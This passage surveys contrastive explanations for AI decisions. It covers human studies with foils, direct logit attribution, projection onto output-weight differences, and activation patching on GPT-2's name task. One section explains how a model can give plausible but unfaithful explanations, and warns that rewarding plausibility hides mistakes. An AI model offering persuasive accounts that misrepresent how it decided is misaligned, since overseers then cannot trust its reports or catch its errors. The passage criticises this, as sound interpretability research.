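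Explanations that people write without instructions are a more direct test of whether they explain by contrast. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot study in which ten people answered 100 commonsense questions and explained their answers in any form they liked. One question was whether someone who wanted a sweeter snack ate the peanuts or the raisins, and a typical explanation was that peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet. People explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76% of the examples from one question set and 64% from the other. These rates are high, but every question offered exactly two answers, which encourages comparison.

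### Human reasons with and without a foil

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared the reasons people give with and without a foil. They used 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators highlighted the words that answered a question such as "Why is this person described as a surgeon?", while others did the same for "Why a surgeon rather than a physician?" Three people annotated each biography for each type of question.

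Annotators highlighted four words on average when given a foil, compared with eight without one. In one surgeon's biography, they highlighted "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" to explain "surgeon" but not "surgeon rather than physician". Their choices were otherwise similar, and annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as those who answered the same one. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

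But the answers may have been similar because the guidelines for the plain question listed all five occupations, which could have led those annotators to contrast the right one with the other four. If they did, naming one foil would narrow the answers without changing them much, which is what happened. A medical degree, for example, distinguishes a surgeon from a nurse but not from a physician.

The drop from eight words to four is not clear evidence either. Eberle and colleagues instructed annotators answering the contrastive question to leave out words that also fit the foil, so the shorter answers partly reflect that instruction. They also put these annotators through a trial and excluded those who agreed poorly with the rest.

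The researchers point out that people highlighted words as reasons for a label they had already been given, so the highlights may not show how people would have reached the label themselves. The researchers also assigned the foils, so the study doesn't show which contrast people would have chosen. Besch and Gerstenberg later studied that question.

### Whether a foil makes a model's reasons more human

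Eberle and colleagues then compared these highlights with attributions from language models. They trained nine models across the whole study, three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. They computed attributions for the fact's logit and for the difference between the fact's logit and a foil's. For the comparison with people, they kept only a model's highest-scoring words in each text, matching the number that people had highlighted.

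Across all the biographies, contrastive and ordinary attributions mostly agreed with people about equally well, even when the people had answered the contrastive question themselves. The largest difference was 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Keeping only the top words hides some differences, because it discards the exact scores and their signs. On the biographies, the correlations between the full contrastive and ordinary attributions were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa and 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. The two kinds of attribution also differed more when the model was unsure between its top two classes, so an average over mostly easy cases understates the effect of a foil. Eberle and colleagues add that dentists and psychologists are easy to tell apart, and that a task with hundreds of similar classes might give a different result. They found similar results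 for Wikipedia descriptions of animals, but those had only eight classes.

They tested only the middle-sized RoBERTa on their other two datasets, which were short texts with positive or negative sentiment. Contrastive and ordinary attributions picked almost exactly the same words in these texts, with an agreement of 0.99. With two classes, "not positive" means "negative", so "Why positive?" and "Why positive rather than negative?" are the same question.

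The two attributions could still differ in principle. If the symptom classifier had only two classes, flu and pneumonia, fever would still get credit for the flu logit but not for the logit difference. However, the usual training loss pushes two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so in a trained network they tend to become negatives of each other. Subtracting one from the other then roughly doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The sentiment results are therefore not evidence for or against contrastive explanations.

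### Using the choice a person would have made

Contrastive explanations might be useful even if they don't resemble people's own reasons. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from them. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a fairly inactive 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI recommended pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low in intensity and that Natalie likes group activities. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

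Buçinca and colleagues got "resistance training" from a second model, which they had trained on choices people made without help. The foil was therefore the choice a person would probably make, not the AI's second choice. Other participants saw a random foil, or chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the answers of 628. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help (or none), then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of those 14 tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers, adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks.

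| Help in the 14 tasks | Correct during those tasks | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a likely choice than from the ordinary explanation, but their accuracy during the assisted tasks was about the same with either. The learning gain was modest, at eight percentage points on a five-question test, or less than half a question.

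It is less certain how much the quality of the foil matters. The likely foil beat the random one by six points (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice. Using the person's own choice as the foil, which ought to be ideal, did not produce significantly more learning than the ordinary explanation, and people whose choices were corrected this way felt less competent.

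Contrastive explanations did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the one that used the likely foil. The foil had little chance of helping, because in those tasks it was a worse choice than the AI's suggestion. A fair test would need a foil that is sometimes better than the AI's suggestion.

The participants were also learning about exercise, not about the AI. When the AI was wrong, its suggestion came from the model of people's choices, but its reasons came from a separate model of an expert's judgment, so they can't have been faithful to how the system chose. The study used one task and tested people immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the learning lasts or carries over to professional decisions.

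### Short explanations from software agents

Winikoff's study of software agents covered explanation length, preference and trust. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated agents, contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed about the same as the full ones grew.

In the user study, people read three scenarios about the pancake robot and three about the rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in the two already described, and had no significant preference in the other two. The two groups that saw explanations didn't differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality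 or level of detail.

Trust did differ between people who saw contrastive explanations and those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. (The paper also gives the last two figures swapped, with 3.17 for the robot and 3.0 for the drone.) But people who saw no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which were not significantly different from those of either group. So the difference may be partly because full explanations reduced trust.

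In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation, so the explanations people prefer are not always the ones that make them confident. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

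Winikoff also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. In that study, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they helped people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write contrastive explanations in ordinary sentences. Paranjape and colleagues studied how people phrase contrasts and turned the common patterns into templates, such as "P is … while Q is …". T5 filled in the blanks, and GPT2-XL used the completed text to choose between two answers. With the largest T5 and no further training, the explanations raised accuracy from 54.8% to 60.3% on Winogrande, a test of filling gaps in sentences, and from 62.6% to 73.4% on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects.

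Crowd workers judged 43% of the contrastive explanations for Winogrande helpful, compared with 23% for an earlier method in which a model asks and answers its own clarifying questions. On PIQA, they judged 33% of the contrastive explanations helpful, compared with 28% for the earlier method. However, the workers saw only questions that the contrastive method had answered correctly and that the model had got wrong without explanations. Even in this favourable sample, they considered only 43% of the contrastive explanations for Winogrande and 39% of those for PIQA factually correct.

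Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether GPT2-XL relied on the explanations it read. They swapped the fact and the foil, so that the explanation said raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet. A model that used the contrast should then tend to choose peanuts. Accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 57.6% on Winogrande and from 73.4% to 69.5% on PIQA. If GPT2-XL had followed the contrast every time, it would have reversed its answers and scored about 40% on Winogrande. The drop was small partly because some swapped explanations didn't favour the other answer; the crowd workers thought that only 67% of those on Winogrande did. Still, the contrast evidently had only a small influence on the model's choices.

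Other researchers use "contrastive" for a pair of explanations, one for each side. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), ChatGPT explained both why a claim was true and why it was false. People judged claims more accurately with the pair than with a single explanation when the single explanation was wrong, but less accurately when it was right, because they had to decide which side to believe. Overall, the pair was not significantly better than letting people read relevant passages. Readers also have to find the difference between the two explanations themselves, which is what Miller complained about in earlier work on explainable AI.

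### Mixed results with counterfactuals and comparisons

Counterfactual explanations have had mixed results in recent experiments. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimated house prices and tried to predict the AI's estimates. Some saw no explanation, and others saw importance scores for each feature, a counterfactual with a single value, or one with a range of values. Only the range significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. It was also the only one that increased trust, as measured by whether people let the AI estimate a price or did it themselves. Most searches for the smallest change produce a single value instead. A range may help because it shows where the output changes more clearly than one example can.

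*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, though six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system liked seeing the proposed manoeuvre compared with alternatives, and one said the comparison had made it easier to accept a proposal. But they also reported a higher workload, which could be a problem in an emergency.

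### Plausible reasons that are not faithful

Many of these studies asked whether people liked or trusted an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg show why that is a poor test. They imagine a reviewer who praises a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. A two-part model classifies the review as negative. The first part selects some words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone.

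Suppose the first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. It has also learned to select the words that people would highlight, so it selects "disappointed". This explanation is very plausible, and the second part did receive only that word. But the reader will think the model made an innocent mistake about "disappointed", when it actually treated a country's name as a sign of a negative review. Adding a foil doesn't help, because "negative rather than positive, because of 'disappointed'" is just as misleading.

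This example is invented, but Eberle and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. Attributions for "nurse" and "surgeon" often included gendered words, which people never highlighted. In the training data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men, so the models had probably learned to use gender as a clue. An attribution that matched the human highlights perfectly would not have shown this.

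Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explainer might want to persuade users, but users need to understand the decision, including when it is wrong. If developers reward a system for plausible explanations, its mistakes become harder to notice.

People are also lenient about the explanations they accept. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants compared explanations of an agent's next action. Some rated certain explanations as equal to or better than the alternative, but later acknowledged that these explanations didn't match the agent's strategy. They reasoned that the explanations could be valid for another strategy. An earlier study, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), found no significant difference in preference between explanations with and without made-up content.

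### Why higher trust is not enough

Suppose the symptom classifier's output for the patient with a fever and a cough were explained as "flu rather than pneumonia, because of the fever". A doctor might find this convincing, although the fever adds the same amount to both scores. The faithful explanation, "because there is no sputum", might make the doctor less confident in the diagnosis, since a patient with pneumonia may not cough anything up. If the patient does have pneumonia, the faithful explanation is more useful because it reduces the doctor's trust in a wrong diagnosis.

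More trust is an improvement only when the outputs deserve it. Winikoff's study couldn't test this because it treated both systems as trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues included wrong advice and asked people how connected they felt to the AI, including questions about trust. People who felt more connected tended to be more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.26), but they also tended to follow wrong advice more often (0.22). How competent people felt was almost uncorrelated with how much they learned.

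Explanations can also distract people from checking the output being explained. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people valued the explanations of an AI's suggestions, but these didn't significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan it was about. They seem to have been reassured by the explanation without examining it as evidence.

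A better test is whether people can predict what the model will do. In Yin and Neubig's experiment, contrast improved people's opinions of the maps much more than their predictions. Another test is to let users check their own ideas against the model. In a method that Jacovi and Goldberg propose, the user names a foil and marks the words that seem to support it, and the model classifies the text from those words alone. If it returns the foil, a search finds the fewest extra words that change the output back to the fact.

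They also automated the procedure and tried it on a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones, which a model had labelled as science and technology. The model labelled the story correctly without the headline, but adding back only "Siemens" or "Users" brought back the wrong label. Neither word is a convincing reason to call the story science, but a developer now knows where the mistake came from.

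## The direction in a hidden state that separates two outputs

Adding and removing words shows which parts of a text a decision depends on, without looking inside the model. Another method examines the last hidden state, the vector of numbers from which the model computes its logits. In most classifiers and language models, this computation is linear. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed list of output weights, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

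Write h for the hidden state, and w(P) and w(Q) for the output weights of the fact and the foil. The logit difference is then

w(P)·h − w(Q)·h = (w(P) − w(Q))·h = u·h

where u is the fact's output weights minus the foil's. So P beats Q exactly when u·h is positive. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, but only the part of it that lies along u affects this one choice. Anything at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits.

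The symptom classifier has no hidden layers, so a patient's symptoms serve as the hidden state. We append a 1 to the symptoms to include the constants in the classifier's formulas. The patient with a fever and a cough then has the state (1, 1, 0, 1). The output weights are (2, 1, 0, 0) for flu and (2, 1, 3, −1) for pneumonia, so u is (0, 0, −3, 1). The two zeros mean that neither fever nor cough can separate these illnesses. The dot product of u with the patient's state is 1, which is flu's lead over pneumonia.

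### Projecting onto the direction

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, proposed keeping only the part of the hidden state that lies along u. The formula for this projection is

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

It preserves the logit difference, because

u·C(h) = (u·h / u·u)(u·u) = u·h

For the patient, u·h is 1 and u·u is 9 + 1 = 10, so the projection is a tenth of u, or (0, 0, −0.3, 0.1). Its dot product with u is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the same as h's.

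Discarding the rest of the state preserves only the difference between the two logits, though. Jacovi and colleagues write in a footnote that this doesn't affect the logits of the fact and the foil, but in this example it lowers flu's logit from 3 to 0 and pneumonia's from 2 to −1. The model would now predict a cold, which has a logit of 0.05.

The projection is always a multiple of u, so the only information it adds to u is a single number that depends on the logit difference. Someone with no symptoms gets the same projection as the patient with a fever and a cough, because flu is one point ahead of pneumonia for both. To find out which features mattered, one still has to change some of them.

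Jacovi and colleagues mostly do this by removing a feature. If the feature is a word, they mask it. For a more abstract feature, such as a person's gender, they train a linear classifier to detect it in the hidden state, remove the direction the classifier uses, and repeat until no linear classifier can find it. Their measure of contrastive behaviour is the fact's share of the two classes' combined probability before the removal minus its share afterward. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the feature supported the foil.

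The measure has two uses:

- With a fixed foil, it ranks features by how much each one favoured the fact over that foil.
- With a fixed feature, it ranks foils by how much the feature counted against each one.

In the symptom classifier, removing the patient's fever lowers flu's share against a cold from 0.82 to 0.38, so fever scores 0.44 with a cold as the foil. With pneumonia as the foil, removing fever leaves flu's share at 0.73, so fever scores 0. A cold would therefore rank first among the foils for fever.

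The two classes' relative probabilities depend only on their logit difference, which the projection preserves, so the measure is the same with or without the projection. The results are contrastive because they compare the two classes' probabilities, rather than because of the projection.

The projection does matter in one of the paper's tests, which measures how much it changes the probabilities of all the classes. For biographies that the model labelled "attorney", the change was 0.53 with "DJ" as the foil and 2.20 with "paralegal". Most of the evidence for "attorney" seems to also separate an attorney from a DJ, but anything attorneys and paralegals have in common can't separate those two jobs.

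### Language inference and biographies

Jacovi and colleagues first checked the method on a model trained on texts with planted words that revealed the label, and the method found those words. They then studied RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on two tasks.

The first was language inference, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had found that models tend to choose entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues asked which alternative this overlap counts against. Overlap scored 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil but only 0.006 with contradiction, a difference that an explanation without a foil would have missed. Consistent with these scores, the model labelled 29% of the sentence pairs with full overlap as contradictions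 and only 6% as neutral.

The negation experiment added a feature instead of removing one. It used 180 sentences rewritten to include a negating word without changing the meaning. Adding negation favoured "contradiction" over "entailment" by 0.195, but over "neutral" by only 0.051.

The second task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Removing gender from the hidden state had by far its largest effect on "paralegal rather than attorney", at 0.804. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. The fourth-largest effect was on "nurse rather than physician", at 0.084.

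Masking names and pronouns instead had a much smaller average effect on "paralegal rather than attorney", about 0.105. Other words may still have revealed the person's gender. Removing every direction linked to gender may also have removed some information about the profession itself, because the two are closely related in the data, so the 0.804 may overstate the role of gender.

The removal can also miss information, because it deletes only what is encoded linearly. If deleting a concept changes nothing, this shows only that the final layer didn't use it. Earlier layers may already have used it to compute something else. Jacovi and colleagues had this problem with negation. Removing it from the hidden state gave inconclusive results, so they rewrote the sentences by hand.

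### Splitting the difference among the network's parts

In a transformer, u can also show which parts of the network favoured P over Q. As with Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI-Logit, this works because the final state is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers added, a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, helped to establish. Each attention layer's addition is in turn the sum of the outputs of several heads, which work in parallel. Leaving aside a final normalisation step, the logit difference splits in the same way:

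u·h = u·(embedding) + u·(output of part 1) + u·(output of part 2) + …

Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the other name's. Three attention heads in the last few layers produce much of this difference by attending to "Mary" and adding a vector that raises its logit. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads keep the model from being very confident when it is wrong.

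*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses the method to compare whole layers in models that distinguish two kinds of elliptic curve. Across 50 of these models, the second feed-forward layer contributed on average 7.5 times as much as a single attention head.

Like the simple attribution from the symptom classifier, direct logit attribution gives a score of 0 to a head that adds nothing, even if activating the head would have made the model choose the foil.

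### The final normalisation

Before computing logits, most transformers normalise the final hidden state by dividing it by a measure of its overall size, which depends on every part at once. Researchers usually treat this divisor as fixed at its value in the actual run. The contributions then still add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant, and their ranking doesn't change.

However, removing one of the parts would also change the divisor. Suppose two parts contribute 4 and 2 before normalisation, and the divisor is 2. The logit difference is 3, and the second part is credited with 1. If removing the second part shrinks the divisor to 1.6, the first part alone gives 4 / 1.6 = 2.5. Removing the second part therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.5, not 1.

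Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the fixed-divisor estimate of the head's effect on the correct token's logit with the actual change when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and normalised again. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They then retrained the model to work with constant divisors, which slightly worsened its predictions but reduced the error to zero. They tested single logits, and the error may be smaller for a logit difference because any error common to both logits cancels.

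### Why a contribution is not yet an effect

Even without normalisation, a part's contribution doesn't measure how the output would change if you changed that part. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final state is a sum, but each layer computes its term from the earlier ones, so changing one term also changes the later ones non-linearly. If a head contributes 2 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts half of what the first one added, removing the first head lowers the difference by only 1. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that contributions can also understate a head's effect, because a head gets no credit if its output becomes relevant to the answer only after a later feed-forward layer transforms it.

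Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case where direct logit attribution gives a wrong answer to a contrastive question. In a small four-layer model, six heads in the third layer remove about 91% of what one head in the first layer adds to the hidden state. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model continues with "bottom" rather than "top", and the method gives the first-layer head a high score for this choice. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score stayed the same. The head raises "bottom" over "top" whatever the prompt is about, so it can't have made the model choose "bottom" here. Other high-scoring heads lost much of their score in the same test.

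Removing one part of a model can also seem to make other parts take over its work. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small that start copying the correct name when the main ones are missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such parts respond to the strength of a signal rather than to damage. In four larger models that judged statements true or false, they gradually weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict and measured the contributions of 81 units in later layers. For 68 of these units, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the strength of the signal. Of those 68, 52 pushed against the signal, so removing it also removed opposition that was already there.

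The contributions are still a reasonable way to decide which heads to test first. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared them with measured effects in Pythia-410M, using prompts that contained two symbols in different proportions. They measured how much the logit difference between two answer words changed with the proportions, then used direct logit attribution to assign part of that change to each of 500 sets of heads per ordering of the symbols. These scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of switching the heads off, and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of replacing their outputs with averages from the opposite prompts. However, Li and colleagues changed the heads only at the last position of the prompt, where there are fewer indirect routes to the output.

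### A direction taken from the answer tokens

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) obtain the separating direction without using the output weights. To compare "Paris" with "Rome", they feed each word into the model separately and subtract one final hidden state from the other. They then run two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how the output of each part of the model changes between them. A part's direct score is the dot product of this change with the separating direction. A further calculation assigns credit to earlier parts that influenced the high-scoring ones.

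The score covers only what changes between the prompts, so it would be close to zero for a head like the one that always favours "bottom". It is less obvious why the direction should work, since the final hidden state of a model reading "Paris" mainly serves to predict the word after "Paris". Saurez and colleagues hypothesise that processing a word alone activates the same parts of the network that would produce it as an answer.

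Circuit Fingerprints tests this by using the scores to select a circuit, a subset of the network that performs a task by itself, and measuring how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's. Across 11 combinations of model and task, the circuits were mostly close to the full model. On the task with Mary and John, the distance for GPT-2 Small was 0.06, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.03 for two methods that use gradients. The better gradient method came closer than Circuit Fingerprints in all 11 combinations. The simpler one came closer in seven, tied in three and was further away in one.

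Saurez and colleagues aimed only to show that the direction contains information similar to what these methods provide, not to outperform them. They left the ordinary u out of the comparison, so it's unclear whether running the answer words through the model adds anything beyond subtracting their output weights.

They also pushed the selected heads along the direction towards the wrong answer. In 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, this reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.014 and the logit difference to −4.07. Activation patching, which copies in values from a run on another prompt, reduced them to 0 and −7.34. The direction can clearly control the output, but pushing a model towards "John" may well make it output "John" even if it normally chooses between the names in another way.

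In a further experiment, directions derived from instructions such as "Answer with joy" steered a small Llama model towards five emotions. A separate classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered answers, compared with 53.1% when the model received only the instruction. Recognition rose from 49% to 88% for joy but fell from 55% to 24% for anger.

The method uses only the last position in the prompt and ignores normalisation. Saurez and colleagues think these simplifications partly explain why it performs worse than the better gradient method.

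### Subtracting the readings of two prompts

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) contrasts two prompts instead of two outputs, and describes the difference using tokens from the model's vocabulary. The method subtracts one prompt's hidden state from the other's and takes the dot product of the result with each token's output weights. The highest-scoring tokens are those the first prompt favours, and the lowest-scoring are those the second favours.

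The same calculation can compare two patients. One has a fever and a cough, (1, 1, 0, 1), and the other has a cough and sputum, (0, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (1, 0, −1, 0), which scores 2 for flu, −1 for pneumonia and 0 for a cold. The difference between the patients therefore favours flu and counts against pneumonia. This is an object contrast. Tuomi cites Lipton and van Fraassen for the idea that the foil determines the explanation.

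Tuomi's main example compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Reading either hidden state by itself at the middle layers gives common words such as "not" and "more", because the two prompts share most of their content. After the subtraction, the top tokens for the hot dog include "delicious" and "flavor", and those for the cold dog include "grooming" and "Bark".

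The subtraction also revealed differences that had no effect on the model's choice. The two hidden states differed in how edible the thing was, how much it resembled a pet, and how hot it was. Tuomi changed the cold-dog state along each of these directions at layer 20 and measured food words' share of the total probability of food and animal words. Changing edibility alone raised the share from 0 to 0.03, reducing the resemblance to a pet alone raised it to 0.01, and doing both raised it to 0.98. Changing temperature had no effect, although it was a large part of the difference between the states. DiffCAM had the same weakness with images.

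Small changes to the prompts can alter the readings. When Tuomi changed only the first word of one prompt from "The" to "the", the first food word fell from fourth to thirteenth place at layer 20. Tuomi therefore recommends making the prompts identical except for the contrast, and putting several shared words before it.

A hidden state can contain information that the readings don't show. Food words appeared at the end of the hot-dog prompt in all three models Tuomi tested, but at the word "dog" itself, a single pair of prompts produced them only in Phi-2. In all three models, a linear classifier trained on other nouns could still tell from the hidden state at "dog" whether the word referred to food. Output weights also may not give a meaningful reading of a middle layer, since the model applies them only to the last one.

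The specific words that appear depend mostly on the model's random starting weights. Tuomi read four contrasts, such as "tomorrow" against "yesterday", in five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in those weights. The top ten words for two versions overlapped by only 8% on average. Yet in every version and for every contrast, the direction favoured words for the expected concept over their opposites. The list of words can suggest what separates two prompts, but this needs a separate test, such as the one that ruled out temperature. Tuomi also chose the published examples from several hundred readings and judged by eye whether the words made sense, so the examples don't show how often the method gives a useful answer.

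## Tracing a contrast through a network's layers

Researchers use activation patching to measure how much a part of a network affects the output, not just what it adds to the logit difference. They copy an internal value from one run of a model into another and record how the output changes.

### Three runs and a score

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small nearly always favours "Mary" (the fact) over "John" (the foil). Changing one word reverses this. If the prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to" instead, the right completion is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

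1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt, and a program saves the output of every part.
2. In the altered run, the model reads the changed prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the changed prompt again, but the program replaces the output of one part, such as an attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

The score is the share of the original logit difference that the patch restores:

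recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the altered run and 1.2 in the patched run. The recovery is then (1.2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.7. A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a negative recovery means it pushed the model further towards "John".

Repeating the third run for every part of a large model is slow. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates all the effects together by taking the gradient of the measure with respect to each part's output in the altered run. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the part's clean and altered outputs gives the estimated effect of patching that part. This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the measure changes linearly with each part's output.

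Researchers can also patch in the other direction by copying altered values into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean value tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting an altered value tests whether the part is necessary for the answer. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings back "Mary", but corrupting only one changes nothing.

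### A foil for the output and a second case for the input

Activation patching involves two contrasts, one between answers and one between prompts. The logit difference sets "John" as the foil. The altered prompt supplies a second case in which the foil actually occurs, as in a bi-factual question. Lipton's difference condition works best with two actual cases that have largely similar histories, and these two prompts differ by a single word. The method of Saurez and colleagues also combines a pair of answers with a pair of prompts.

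The pair of inputs has to fit the pair of outputs being compared. In the symptom classifier, suppose the clean case is the patient with a fever and a cough, and the altered case is the patient with a cough and sputum. Flu's lead over pneumonia is 1 in the clean case and −2 in the altered case. Copying the lack of sputum from the clean case into the altered case restores the lead to 1, a recovery of 1. Copying the fever instead leaves the lead at −2, a recovery of 0.

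Patching can't explain why the output was flu rather than pneumonia if the altered case is a patient with only a cough. That patient is diagnosed with a cold, but flu's lead over pneumonia is 1 for both patients. There is therefore no difference to restore, and calculating the recovery score would require dividing by zero.

The choice of output number matters just as much. The table shows the recovery for the first pair of patients under three measures.

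| Measure | Copying the fever | Copying the lack of sputum |
|---|---|---|
| Flu logit | 1 | 0 |
| Flu logit minus pneumonia logit | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of flu | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Attributing the flu logit alone assigns all the credit to the fever, because it omits the fever's effect on the pneumonia logit. Sputum gets less than half the credit for the probability because a patient with only a cough most likely has a cold.

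### How GPT-2 chooses between the two names

Wang and colleagues (2022) mostly used path patching, a finer version of the technique in which a head's replaced output reaches only certain later parts of the network. Their altered prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. They copied values from these prompts into the original run and looked for the heads whose replaced outputs changed Mary's lead over John the most.

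Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main ones work in three steps:

- Several heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- Four heads carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer the next group away from "John".
- Three heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The information in the second step is mostly about where the first "John" was, and less about the name itself.

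This circuit explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, so other words must often have had substantial probability. A head that raised the logits of all names equally would not affect the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, since such a head does not help choose between the names.

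To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the prompts with unrelated names. The correct name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit, produced a lead within 0.1 of the full model's. So a circuit can score well on this test while omitting parts that the model uses.

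They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The full model evidently has other ways of choosing the name. For example, removing all three copying heads lowered the lead by only 5%.

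### Results that depend on the set-up

Zhang and Nanda tried to find the same circuit with ordinary activation patching. They used 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary", they found only one of the three copying heads. When they changed the first two names to random ones, nearly every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that the two changes trace different information through the network.

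Some researchers alter a prompt by adding random noise to a word's embedding. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts the model's normal operation. The copying heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name on ordinary prompts, but with noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the four steering heads brought back the whole logit difference after a name swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

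The measure also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found. With the name swap, they found both heads that lower the correct name's logit when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. In the altered run, the probability of "Mary" was already 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than that. They recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference.

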